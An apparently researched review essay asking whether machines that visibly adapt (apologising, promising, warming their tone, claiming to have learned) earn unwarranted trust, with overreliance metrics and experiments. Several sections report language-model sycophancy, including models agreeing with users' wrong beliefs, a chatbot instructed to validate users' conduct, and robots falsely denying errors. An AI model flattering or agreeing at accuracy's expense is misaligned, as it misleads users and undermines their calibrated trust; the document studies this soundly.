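# Do machines that visibly adapt to feedback earn more trust than they deserve?

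## What trust, reliance and visible adaptation mean, and how they are measured

Visible adaptation is any change in a machine's words or behaviour that the user can see and takes as a response to the user or to an error. Examples include a robot apologising for dropping a part, and a chatbot softening its tone with an annoyed user or reporting that it has remembered a correction. Researchers in human–robot and human–computer interaction study how such changes affect people's trust. They worry that a visible change can leave the machine as prone to error as before, yet lead people to follow it more than its performance justifies.

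*What If It Is Wrong* (Karli, Cao and Huang, 2023) reports a cooking experiment that comes close to the typical situation. Participants cooked two recipes with a robot arm that fetched the ingredients. In each recipe, the arm delivered one wrong item, such as a mushroom when the recipe called for sausage, and then replaced it with the right one. The robot commented on its error only in the second recipe. Three seconds after the mistake, it said, "Oops. I think I made a mistake", and for about half the participants it added, "I will make sure to do better next time."

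The session ended with that recipe, so nobody had to act on the promise. Suppose there had been a third recipe, and the robot had added that it had now learned to tell the ingredients apart. The cook would then have had to decide whether to take the next item straight to the chopping board or check it against the recipe first. If the third recipe had run on the same program, with its one scripted error per recipe, the cook would have done well to check, because the promise did not change what the arm would hand over.

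### Trust, reliance and calibration

What the cook feels about the robot may not match what the cook does next, and researchers call the first trust and the second reliance. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definition researchers still use, describes trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of following the machine, using it or delegating to it. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and the person acts on that intention only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because there is no time to engage it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes the opposite case, in which a person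 has little trust in a system but has to rely on it anyway.

Trust is warranted when it matches how well the machine performs on the task at hand. Calibration is how closely a person's trust or reliance tracks that performance. Lee and See draw it as a graph, with the machine's capability along the bottom and trust up the side. Trust matches capability on the diagonal, and it is called overtrust above that line and distrust below it. In their example of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In their example of distrust, operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the potential benefit. The matching terms for behaviour are overreliance, which means following a machine when it is wrong, and underreliance, which means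 rejecting it when it is right.

Lee and See also describe how specific trust can be. A person's trust has high functional specificity if it attaches to particular functions of a machine, and high temporal specificity if it changes as the machine's capability changes. Both matter when a machine adapts. A cook who sees the robot stop confusing mushrooms with sausages has grounds for trusting it with sausages, but much weaker grounds for trusting it with the oven.

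A high trust score alone cannot show that trust is excessive, because a trust questionnaire doesn't measure performance. Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, compared a robot that encouraged and guided people through a puzzle game with a neutral version of the same robot. On one questionnaire, scaled from 0 to 100, the encouraging robot scored 67 and the neutral one 39. Task accuracy was 66% with the encouraging robot and 60% with the neutral one, a difference that chance could easily produce among 24 people. But a trust score of 67 doesn't mean that people expected the robot to be right 67% of the time, and 39 may have been too low for the neutral robot. Accuracy also depended on both the person and the robot. The encouraging robot gave helpful guidance in 84% of exchanges, compared with 68% for the neutral one, so some of the extra trust may have been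 a fair response to better help. The accuracy figures therefore give reason to suspect that the extra trust was unearned, but they don't show which group misjudged its robot.

### Four kinds of visible adaptation

Lee and See divide the information people base their trust on into performance (what the machine does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). These categories are useful here because different kinds of visible adaptation give the user different kinds of information.

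A *responsive manner* means adjusting speech and help to the user's apparent state. When Heron and Lau's encouraging robot detected frustration, it would say something like "I can tell you're frustrated, don't worry! we can reason through this together". After a silence, the neutral robot said only "I'm ready for your next question." Such sympathy suggests that the machine is on the user's side, which is at best information about its purpose, not about whether its next hint will be correct.

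*Trust repair* is what a machine says or does after an error to restore trust. The University of Michigan's *Robots who goof* describes an experiment in which people did quality assurance while a virtual robot read serial numbers and loaded boxes, and gives an example of each common type of repair. The apology was "I'm sorry I got the wrong box", the explanation was "I see that was the wrong serial number", and the promise was "I'll do better next time and get the right box". In the denial, the robot said that it had picked the correct box and that something else must have gone wrong. Compensation, where the machine or its owner makes up for the loss, is also a form of trust repair.

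Among repair statements, an apology makes no commitment about the machine's future behavior, a promise makes one, and some explanations go further and report a repair already made. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), one of the delivery robot's scripted explanations blames a smudge on its cameras and adds that a staff member has cleaned the lens. If that were true, the user would have good reason to expect fewer wrong deliveries, but the user can't tell from the explanation alone whether the lens was cleaned.

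Repair can also be physical. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, had 54 people assemble tangram puzzles with a robot that was scripted to fail on the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. Sometimes the robot offered only a vague apology ("Something might have gone wrong with me") and left any fixing to the person. At other times it named the fault, apologised and, where it had misplaced a piece or failed to grip one, corrected the error. These corrections fixed the immediate problem but did not reduce the failure rate, because the later failures were already scripted. A user who watches a machine correct an error cannot tell from the correction alone whether the machine has become less likely to repeat it.

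*Improving performance* is adaptation that the user can see in the results, because the machine makes mistakes less often than before. These results are direct but noisy evidence of performance. In rounds of 30 items, a system with a fixed 80% chance of being right on each item will average 24 right, but in about one round in eight it will get 27 or more by luck. A user who sees 24 and then 27 may think the system has learned.

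The remaining kind is a *claim to have learned from the user*. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) tested a false claim of this kind. Participants checked whether a system had correctly found human faces in photographs, over three rounds of 30 images. The researchers had prepared every output in advance, with 80% correct in each round, but they told some participants that the system would use their feedback to update itself between rounds. They also added a 45-second pause, with a message that the system needed the time to update.

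Commercial chatbots complicate this because their claims to have learned are often partly true. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026), in *The User-In-Context Framework*, observe that people who use a chatbot with memory are responding to a version of it that their earlier conversations helped create. Such a chatbot may well have learned that its user likes short answers, but that does not necessarily make it more accurate about tax law.

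### Real change and displayed change

The distinction between real and displayed change applies to all four kinds. Real change alters how well the machine performs, while displayed change is any sign or statement from the machine that it has changed. Either can occur without the other, which gives four combinations.

| | The machine displays a change | The machine displays no change |
|---|---|---|
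| **Performance changes** | *Announced change.* A delivery robot reports a cleaned lens and does misread fewer room numbers. More trust is warranted, up to the size of the gain. | *Silent change.* An update makes an assistant better or worse and nobody tells the user. Trust lags behind performance, in either direction. |
| **Performance stays the same** | *Empty display.* A robot promises to do better and errs as often as before. **Any trust this adds is unearned.** | *No change.* Trust has no new reason to move, apart from what the user learns by watching the machine work. |

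Unearned trust belongs in the lower left cell, where the display changes but the performance does not. It can also occur in the cell above, when a machine overstates a real improvement. If accuracy rises by two points but the announcement leads people to expect ten, the trust based on the other eight is unearned.

Trust can also be unearned without being excessive. Suppose a user thinks an 80% accurate system is right 60% of the time, then raises that estimate to 75% after a well-worded apology. The new estimate is closer to the truth, but the apology was no evidence of accuracy, and a second one could just as easily raise the estimate past 80%. An experiment therefore has to establish both whether the display of adaptation changed people's trust and how their trust then compares with the machine's performance.

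### Questionnaires, accuracy estimates and behaviour

Questionnaires record trust as an attitude. Karli and colleagues used a 40-item scale and averaged the answers into a score from 0 to 100. Honeycutt and colleagues had people rate their agreement, on a seven-point scale, with three statements such as "The system performs reliably." Even established scales measure different things. One of the two that Heron and Lau used measures judgements of performance, such as the percentage of the time the robot was reliable. The other focuses more on feelings, with items such as whether the robot's movements made the person uneasy. A friendlier manner could plausibly change answers about unease without changing what people expect the robot to get right.

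Estimates of accuracy put belief and performance on the same scale. After each round Honeycutt and colleagues asked participants what percentage of the system's outputs had been correct, and told them to judge without counting. Subtraction then gives the accuracy gap:

accuracy gap = believed accuracy − actual accuracy

If actual accuracy is 80%, a participant who estimates 90% has a gap of +10 percentage points, and one who estimates 65% has a gap of −15. A positive gap means the participant overestimates accuracy, which a trust score alone can't show. But the gap doesn't measure whether participants know when the assistant is right, even if they correctly estimate how often it is.

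The remaining option is to measure behaviour. Karli and colleagues recorded whether participants cut up the wrong ingredient or put it in the pot. Studies of AI advice more often use a judge-advisor procedure, in which a person answers a question alone, sees the machine's advice and then gives a final answer; 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used two or more steps of this kind. The first answer shows whether the person already agreed with the machine. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that a final answer matching the machine's does not show reliance if the person thought so all along.

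Two rates capture the errors that reliance can produce:

overreliance rate = wrong advice followed ÷ wrong advice given

underreliance rate = right advice rejected ÷ right advice given

Suppose an assistant advises on 100 yes-or-no questions and is right on 70. The user follows 60 of the 70 right answers and 21 of the 30 wrong ones. The overreliance rate is 21 ÷ 30, or 70%. The user rejected 10 right answers, so the underreliance rate is 10 ÷ 70, or 14%. The user also rejected 9 wrong answers, and rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question gives the right one. The user therefore ends with 60 + 9 = 69 correct, compared with 70 from following the assistant every time.

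Suppose the assistant now apologises for its mistakes without getting any better, and the user follows 66 of the right answers and 27 of the wrong ones. Underreliance falls to 6% and overreliance rises to 90%, but the number of correct final answers is still 69 (66 + 3). Final accuracy, which 16 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review reported, would not change, although the user has become far more willing to accept wrong advice. Studies therefore need to report the two rates together.

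Overreliance rates also need a baseline, because a person who ignores the machine and guesses will still match some of its wrong answers. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) uses the same definition of overreliance, the percentage of wrong predictions that a person accepts. Its experiments used mazes with four exits because guessing matches a wrong answer 25% of the time with four options, compared with 50% with two. In the yes-or-no example, guessing would match 15 of the 30 wrong answers on average.

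Researchers also disagree about what to divide by. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only the cases where the user's first answer differed from the machine's. If the user in the example first gave the same wrong answer as the assistant on 12 of the 30 items, there were 18 disagreements, and the user switched to the assistant's answer in 9 of them. The same behaviour then gives an overreliance rate of 50% instead of 70%. Raees and Papangelis list another version, which divides by all initial disagreements, including those where the advice was right. Percentages from different studies are comparable only when the denominators match.

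Where the answer is a number, such as a price or a duration, people can move part of the way towards the advice. The weight of advice measures how far they go:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

Someone who first guesses 40 minutes, is advised 60 and settles on 55 has moved 15 of the 20 minutes toward the advice, a weight of 0.75. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it fully. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero. Judging whether 0.75 is too much or too little requires knowing the true duration. The advice improved the estimate if the true duration was 58 minutes, but made it worse if it was 42.

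All the behavioural measures assume a clear piece of advice, a moment of decision and a correct answer. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that conversation with a chatbot often has none of these, because influence builds up over many turns, a single reply can be partly right, and a question about a career or a marriage has no correct answer to check against. They propose tracking how much of a chatbot's text users keep in their own work, whether users check its sources, and whether they reach their goals. Most of the firm numbers so far come from tasks with right answers, and there is less evidence about open-ended advice.

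### Three views of visible adaptation

One view is that a responsive manner inflates trust, because people assume that a machine that attends to them is competent before it has shown that it is. Another is that people are too unforgiving of machines' errors for a machine's words to do much harm. Evidence for this second view includes experiments on algorithm aversion, the habit of avoiding an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it does better than the alternative. It also includes results like those in *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), where no repair strategy had fully restored people's opinion of a robot's ability after three errors. A third view is that visible improvement is real evidence about a machine, so people who trust it more after watching it improve are learning from what they see.

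## The view that a responsive manner raises trust beyond performance

According to this view, a responsive manner inflates trust because people may take a pleasant exchange as evidence of competence. They usually can't check whether a machine's next answer will be right, but they notice at once whether it is attentive and friendly.

Manner is also much easier to change than competence. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, made a chatbot warm by adding instructions such as "You are a warm, friendly assistant." Such an instruction would not have taught it the answers to the obscure factual questions in their experiment. Many language models also tend to agree with users already. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites tests in which models from seven families agreed with a wrong belief 63.7% of the time on average when a user simply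 stated it. A company can therefore raise users' ratings of an assistant by tuning it to please them, without reducing its errors.

An early source of the idea is *What Robots Can Teach Us About Intimacy*, a 2016 paper by Gurit Birnbaum and colleagues on how a robot's responsiveness reassures people who disclose something personal to it. Someone who confides in a robot isn't looking for a correct answer and may want only reassurance. The worry about unearned trust arises when a robot with the same manner gives help that can be wrong. Heron and Lau, who cite Birnbaum's paper, tested a responsive robot on puzzles with right and wrong answers.

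### A robot that encouraged its partner

In many robot experiments, a hidden operator controls the robot and smooths over its failures. Heron and Lau used a small mobile robot called Misty II with no hidden operator. Software transcribed what the participant said, a language model chose the reply, and the researcher left the room.

The 29 participants played investigators looking for a missing laboratory robot. They first had five minutes to pick the thief out of 24 suspects. Misty had the correct answer but could respond only to yes-or-no questions about the thief's appearance, such as whether the thief wore a hat. Participants then had ten minutes to work out the missing robot's location from technical logs. Misty did not have the answer to this task and could offer only general advice, which participants were free to ignore.

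The neutral and responsive robots ran on the same hardware and language model. The responsive one estimated the participant's emotional state from the transcribed words and offered unprompted hints when progress stalled, while the neutral one gave basic guidance and otherwise helped only when asked. Heron and Lau later coded every exchange by hand. Their main analysis covers 24 people and excludes five others because the robot could barely understand what they said.

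| | Neutral robot (10 people) | Responsive robot (14 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Turns with encouragement | 0% | 36% |
| Turns with words such as "we" and "let's" | 5% | 42% |
| Turns in which the robot reasoned aloud | 12% | 37% |
| Turns with helpful guidance | 68% | 84% |
| Turns with misleading or incorrect guidance | 8% | 2% |
| Trust, questionnaire centred on feelings (0–100) | 39 | 67 |
| Trust, questionnaire centred on performance (0–100) | 59 | 77 |
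| Found the thief (robot required) | 3 of 10 | 9 of 14 |
| Overall task accuracy | 60% | 66% |

The table appears at first to support the view well, because the gaps in trust are large and the gap in accuracy is small. Participants also trusted the responsive robot's competence more. On three items about reliability, including "I trusted that the robot would give me accurate answers", it averaged 65 and the neutral robot averaged 40. Participants whose robot expressed more empathy reported more trust, with correlations of 0.53 and 0.65 on the two questionnaires, but their trust had little to do with how well they did on the puzzles. Heron and Lau conclude that the quality and tone of the interaction shaped trust more than success did.

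But the responsive robot was also the better assistant. It gave helpful guidance more often and misled people less. On the task that nobody could solve without the robot, its partners succeeded about twice as often (64% against 30%). If the two robots were equally useful, a gap at least that large would turn up about one time in ten (p = .10), so the result doesn't establish an advantage, though with only 24 people it doesn't rule one out either. The gap doesn't show in the overall accuracy figure because that figure also includes the questions about the missing robot's location, where help was optional.

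The performance questionnaire's answers are percentages, so its scores can be roughly compared with the share of turns that contained helpful guidance. The groups differed by 18 points on the questionnaire and by 16 points in the share of helpful turns. The questionnaire covers more than helpfulness, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if participants had simply noticed the better help.

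Some of the gap may also arise because the trust questionnaires include items about the robot's manner. One includes the statement "The robot seemed to care about helping me", and the other asks how often the robot was "supportive" and "responsive". High scores on these items accurately describe the responsive robot's manner but are no evidence about the quality of its answers. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, found a similar gap between manner and ability in people's ratings of a four-legged robot doing construction-style tasks. After a failure, the robot displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance, and participants regained 44% of their lost trust in one task and 38% in the other. Most of the recovery was on items about interaction and communication, while competence ratings recovered only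 partly.

The size of Heron and Lau's effect is uncertain too. They assigned people at random at sign-up, but replacements for no-shows took the next free slot. Seven of the 13 people assigned to the neutral robot had used robots before, compared with four of the 16 assigned to the responsive one. Sessions with the responsive robot also ran about two minutes longer, which gave people more time to warm to it. The trust gap shrank to between 13 and 16 points after adjusting for attitudes towards robots and whether people were native English speakers.

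The responsive robot's advantage shrank again, to about 7 points on each questionnaire, when Heron and Lau put the five excluded people back. The 95% intervals then ran from roughly −2 to 16 or 17, so they included zero. Heron and Lau had a good reason for the exclusion, since a robot that can't understand people can't respond to them. But they acknowledge that excluding these people may have inflated the result, because a robot's manner could affect how well people communicate with it. If manner worked independently of performance, the responsive robot should have kept some of its advantage when communication failed, but five failed sessions are too few to show whether it did.

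### The same answer in a warmer tone

To isolate the effect of manner, Yazan and colleagues kept the help constant by writing the answers first and changing only their tone. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and each participant saw three wrong answers. The neutral group saw the plain answer. The warm group saw the same answer rewritten by the chatbot with emojis and emotional words, opening with "Amazing question!" and closing with an offer to explore the topic further. Participants could click a button to open a Google search or consult any other source.

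Participants agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more than with the neutral chatbot's, but agreement with right answers did not differ significantly. Warmth therefore increased overreliance in this experiment without clearly reducing underreliance. Unlike Heron and Lau's two robots, the two chatbots gave the same information. Participants did not give their own answers before seeing the chatbot's, so the agreement includes cases where they would have given the same answer anyway, but random assignment should have spread these cases evenly across the two groups.

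The experiment doesn't show whether the warm chatbot's users trusted it more, because Yazan and colleagues measured people's general trust in chatbots, not their trust in the one they used. They suggest that the wrong answers left people uncertain and that warmth then made them more likely to agree. Whether participants checked the answers depended mostly on what they already thought of chatbots, not on warmth, and some checked every answer while others checked none. The two chatbots differed only modestly in tone, with participants rating the neutral one 4.8 out of 7 for warmth and the warm one 5.7.

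Earlier results on warmth are mixed. In the study that best fits the view, Takayanagi and colleagues (2025) found that people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was objectively worse. But Xiao and colleagues (2024) found that warmth did not make people more willing to accept a chatbot. Yazan and colleagues cite both studies. In commercial products, tone and accuracy may be linked. Training a model to be warm can make it less accurate, according to a 2026 *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher that *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) cites.

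### Assistants that take the user's side

An AI system can also please users by agreeing with them, which changes the content of its advice as well as its tone. Researchers call it sycophancy when a system agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy. The best-known user experiments on sycophancy are in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The version published in *Science* in 2026 brought the number of participants to 2,405.

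In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Participants then read an AI reply that sided with either the poster or the forum. In another experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight rounds of chat. The researchers had told one version of the model to treat the participant's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

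Participants rated the model that took their side 6–8% higher for "performance trust" (qualities such as being capable and dependable) and 6–9% higher for "moral trust" (qualities such as truthfulness and integrity). They were also 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. In the Reddit experiment, participants put more trust in the reply that contradicted the human consensus. If that consensus is the standard of good advice, they trusted the worse reply more. No such standard exists for the participants' own conflicts, and the model that took their side may sometimes have been right.

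A friendly tone affected trust much less than agreement did. In the Reddit experiment, Cheng and colleagues also wrote each reply in two styles, one warm and casual like a close friend's and the other machine-like. Style had no overall effect on either kind of trust, although it slightly changed how much agreement raised moral trust. This is some evidence against the idea that a pleasant tone raises trust, and suggests that people cared more about whose side the reply took.

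Every participant used a model that either approved or disapproved, so the 6–9% difference could reflect a gain from approval, a loss from disapproval, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) addresses the problem by comparing an agreeing assistant with an impartial one, and two of its studies add an assistant that challenges the user. It focuses on what happens to people's relationships with other humans.

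Evidence on trust comes from *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), which compared four versions of the same language model. One had no special instructions, an "objective" one put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful, and two sycophantic ones flattered the user to different degrees. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. In another, 198 people received feedback on emails they had written.

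Participants trusted the objective version less than the ordinary one, and found it less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. The two sycophantic versions scored no higher than the ordinary one on any of these ratings, perhaps partly because the ordinary one was already quite sycophantic. On one benchmark it agreed with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the objective version and 89.5% for the more sycophantic one. So part of what Cheng and colleagues measured may have been a penalty for disagreement. But Naveed and Fain had only about 50 people per version in each study, so they could easily have missed a gain as small as 6–9%.

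The objective version clearly deserved more trust on one measure of performance. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a different answer to factual questions, it was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the more sycophantic one. Participants were discussing opinions and emails, so they saw none of this, and their ratings are no sign of carelessness. But the ratings do show that an assistant can lose trust through the same habit that makes it more reliable. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), which compares a more and a less sycophantic chatbot on technical problems, describes such a case. One participant brought a mistaken theory about a machine-learning model to the less sycophantic chatbot, which attributed the trouble to overfitting, meaning the model had fitted its training data too closely. The participant didn't believe it and rated the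 chatbot's reliability as low.

People may still do better with an agreeable assistant than without one. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which people talked to a measurably sycophantic model about a broad set of decisions. This made them more confident in their choices and, where a correct answer existed, more accurate on average. Instructions that made the model more sycophantic weakened its tendency to bring people's choices closer together, but there was little sign that users or market forces favour the more distorting versions. An assistant can therefore win some trust merely by agreeing and still give advice that deserves more trust than it gets. The paper acknowledges that sycophancy may do more harm in politics and in conflicts between groups.

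### When friendly agreement seems insincere

The effects of friendliness and agreement on trust don't always add together. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied the two separately while 224 people talked with an assistant about self-driving cars. Half the participants talked to an assistant that praised them, and half to one with a neutral tone. Within each half, the assistant either changed its position to match the participant's or kept presenting both the benefits and the risks.

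When the assistant praised people, changing its position made it seem less authentic than staying balanced did (3.55 against 4.03 on a seven-point scale). When its tone was neutral, changing its position made it seem more authentic (4.09 against 3.71). Participants who found an assistant authentic also tended to trust it. Sun and Wang conclude that agreement lowers trust when it comes with praise and raises it when the tone is neutral.

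The comments help to explain the pattern. Twenty-six of the people whose assistant both praised them and adopted their view expressed scepticism about it, and one compared it to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously. When the tone was neutral, people could take the agreement as a sign that their arguments were good. One participant who noticed the bot agreeing said, "I think I was making good points about the future of driverless cars". If the concern is unearned trust, agreement in a neutral tone is more troubling than agreement with praise, because the user has less reason to suspect it.

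The evidence for the drop in trust is indirect, however. Sun and Wang estimate it by combining the assistant's effect on authenticity with the link between authenticity and trust. That link is a correlation, and people who trust an assistant for other reasons may also find it more authentic. In the same experiment, praise gave people a stronger sense of dealing with a social being, and agreement left them less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws. Both reactions were associated with higher trust. The praising assistants were also rated only slightly friendlier than the neutral ones, with averages of 4.97 and 4.81.

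Cruder flattery had a larger effect in Carro's *Flattering to Deceive* (2024). One hundred people answered three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. They gave their own answer first, then half consulted ordinary ChatGPT and half consulted a version built to agree with whatever they had said. They had to use the assistant for the first question but could choose whether to use it for the other two. Forty-seven of the 50 people with ordinary ChatGPT used and followed it throughout, compared with 29 of the 50 with the agreeing version.

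Probably fewer than 29 people trusted the agreeing version, because they could follow it by keeping their own answers. Of the 16 who followed it throughout without learning the correct answers, 15 said its responses were unreliable, and 12 gave its habit of agreeing as the reason. But flattery may not account for all the lost trust. Carro told half of each group the correct answer after each question, and in the flattered group reported trust fell significantly only among those who could see the errors this way. The experiment was also designed to favour blatant sycophancy. Carro excluded 70 participants (41%), some of them because the agreeing version had mistakenly prioritised accuracy.

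Some people reach the same conclusion outside the laboratory. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyses online discussions of ChatGPT. Serious concern about its sycophancy appeared in about 9% of them. Some users said its feedback became meaningless once they realised it would validate any position, while others welcomed the support. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) also reports mixed reactions. People found the responses they judged more sycophantic to be more empathetic, but not more trustworthy.

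Users can react this way only if they notice the flattery, and many don't. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, participants' ratings of helpfulness and reliability gave little sign that they had noticed how sycophancy changed the chatbot's answers. One participant did worse with the more sycophantic chatbot and blamed their own uninformed questions. Another thought the chatbot had offered no alternative ideas because they hadn't asked open-ended questions.

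## The view that people punish erring machines and apologies change little

On this view, people who have seen a machine make a mistake usually trust it too little, and an apology or a promise restores only a fraction of the lost trust. Visible adaptation would then do little to reduce distrust, and there would be little reason to worry that it inflates trust. An apology might even help if it kept people from abandoning a machine that performs better than they do.

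The view combines two lines of research. Psychologists have studied whether people drop a forecasting algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, and robotics researchers have studied what a robot can say to regain trust after a mistake. But the forecasting algorithms never apologised, and the robot experiments mostly measured trust without testing whether people would have done better with the robot or without it.

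### Betting on a person or an algorithm

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran five experiments on why people reject algorithms that outperform them. In one, 361 people played admissions officers for a business school. They read applicants' test scores, interview ratings and other details, and predicted each applicant's later success as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model built from past students' records also predicted each applicant's percentile from the same details.

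Most participants first went through 15 practice applicants and learned how each had turned out. Some saw only their own forecasts, some only the model's and some both, while a control group had no practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten new applicants, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

The model was the better choice, with average earnings of $1.78 compared with $1.38 for people's own forecasts. But people who had seen its forecasts were much less likely to choose it than people who had not, even though across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model beat the human. Seeing the human's larger errors did not make people significantly less likely to choose the human.

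People's pride in their own judgement doesn't fully explain this, because the pattern held when the alternative to the model was a stranger's forecasts. It also held when 1,036 people estimated how US states ranked by number of airline passengers, a task on which people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's.

These results clearly show that people relied too little on the model, but they don't show that people underestimated its accuracy. In the admissions experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants how often they thought each forecaster came within five percentiles. The average earnings give the true rates. Each forecast that close earned $1, so $1.78 from ten forecasts means that about 18% of them were within five percentiles.

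| Share of forecasts within five percentiles | The model | Participants themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 18% | 14% |
| Believed by the control group | 47% | 37% |
| Believed after seeing only the model's forecasts | 28% | 33% |
| Believed after seeing both | 37% | 32% |

People who had watched the model err still overestimated its accuracy by 10 to 19 percentage points. Their estimates were closer to the truth than the control group's, but they made a worse choice because they also overestimated themselves. Those who had seen both sets of forecasts even believed, on average, that the model was more accurate than they were. Dietvorst and colleagues found that most people choose the model only when they have more confidence in it than in the human, and tend to pick the human when their confidence in both is equal.

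In the airline experiment, however, people who had seen both forecasters thought the model's estimates were off by 6.5 ranks on average, when they were really off by about 4.4. Their estimate of the human's average error was almost exactly right. So the same kind of experience led people to overestimate both how often a model would be nearly right and how large its average error was.

Four of the experiments also asked people to compare the model's abilities with the human forecaster's. On a scale where 3 meant no difference and 5 meant the human was much better, "learning from mistakes" averaged between 3.7 and 3.9, and "getting better with practice" scored about the same. Participants therefore thought humans learn better than algorithms. This is a weaker belief than thinking algorithms can't learn at all, and a reasonable one about a formula fitted to old data. Dietvorst and colleagues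 suggest that convincing people that models can learn might reduce the aversion. But people might be convinced even if the model in front of them wasn't learning anything, and they would then trust it more than it deserved.

### How each kind of repair might work

The usual strategies for repairing trust appeal to different reasons for trusting a machine. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* tested several of these strategies on people supervising a delivery robot.

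An apology is supposed to repair trust by prompting forgiveness. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* describes it as the most widely used strategy. An apology may also be informative, because a machine that apologises at the right moment has apparently noticed its error, and it can't correct errors it doesn't notice. But users can't tell whether the machine noticed the error itself or a programmer scheduled the apology in advance, as happens in most experiments.

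An explanation such as "I mixed up the room numbers" works by informing the user what kind of error to look for next time, even if nothing has been fixed. If the user believes it, they can reasonably trust the robot less with room numbers but no less with driving down a corridor.

A user can check a promise, such as "I'll make sure it doesn't happen again", because later events can show it to be false.

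A denial shifts the blame elsewhere. When the delivery robot said "The problem was with the room info given to me", it implied that the error was not evidence about its own ability. If that is true, the denial corrects an unwarranted loss of trust, but if it is false, the denial hides evidence that the user needs to judge the robot's ability.

Relying more on a machine after compensation is not necessarily overreliance. If a delivery company refunded the fee whenever its robot went to the wrong room, the robot would be no more accurate, but a customer could sensibly use it more because a wrong delivery would cost less.

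### A small effect on average

Esterwood and Robert (2022), of the University of Michigan, wrote that each of the four verbal strategies had generally seemed effective. Three years later they pooled the results of 22 experiments with 3,763 participants, each of which included a group whose robot offered no repair after its error. This comparison matters because trust can recover without any repair when the robot goes on to work properly.

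*Repairing Trust in Robots?* (2025), a meta-analysis, found that strategies for repairing trust had a small overall effect. Apologies and explanations did best, but no strategy had more than limited success. Hindi (2025), in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*, quotes Esterwood as calling the effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful."

Researchers usually call an effect small when it is about a fifth of a standard deviation. If a repair attempt had an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who heard it would report more trust than a randomly chosen person who did not about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if it had no effect. That would disappoint an engineer who hoped an apology would undo the damage from an error. It also counts against the strongest version of the worry about unearned trust, that a machine can regain trust after any mistake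 through what it says.

But the average effect of repair can be small either because repair never does much or because it works well in some situations and fails or backfires in others. The individual experiments suggest that the situation matters a great deal.

### When repair works and when it backfires

In *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019), 82 people played a tablet game against a small humanoid robot called Echo. Players scored points by shooting asteroids. Occasionally one player received a power-up, which could be used either to score from every asteroid on the screen or to freeze the opponent for 15 seconds. Echo promised not to freeze the participant, then broke that promise in the third round.

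Echo presented this as a slip to some participants ("Oh no! I hit the wrong button!") and gloated to others ("Yes! You're immobilized!"). After the round, it either apologised or denied pushing the button. The participants then received a power-up of their own. Freezing Echo earned fewer points than shooting asteroids, and many who froze it said they wanted to retaliate.

Fourteen percent of participants froze Echo at their first opportunity when it had claimed a slip and apologised. The share was 29% when it had claimed a slip and then denied it, 30% when it had gloated and then apologised, and 60% when it had gloated and then denied everything. An apology produced higher trust ratings than a denial after a supposed slip (3.5 against 2.7 on a seven-point scale), but not after gloating.

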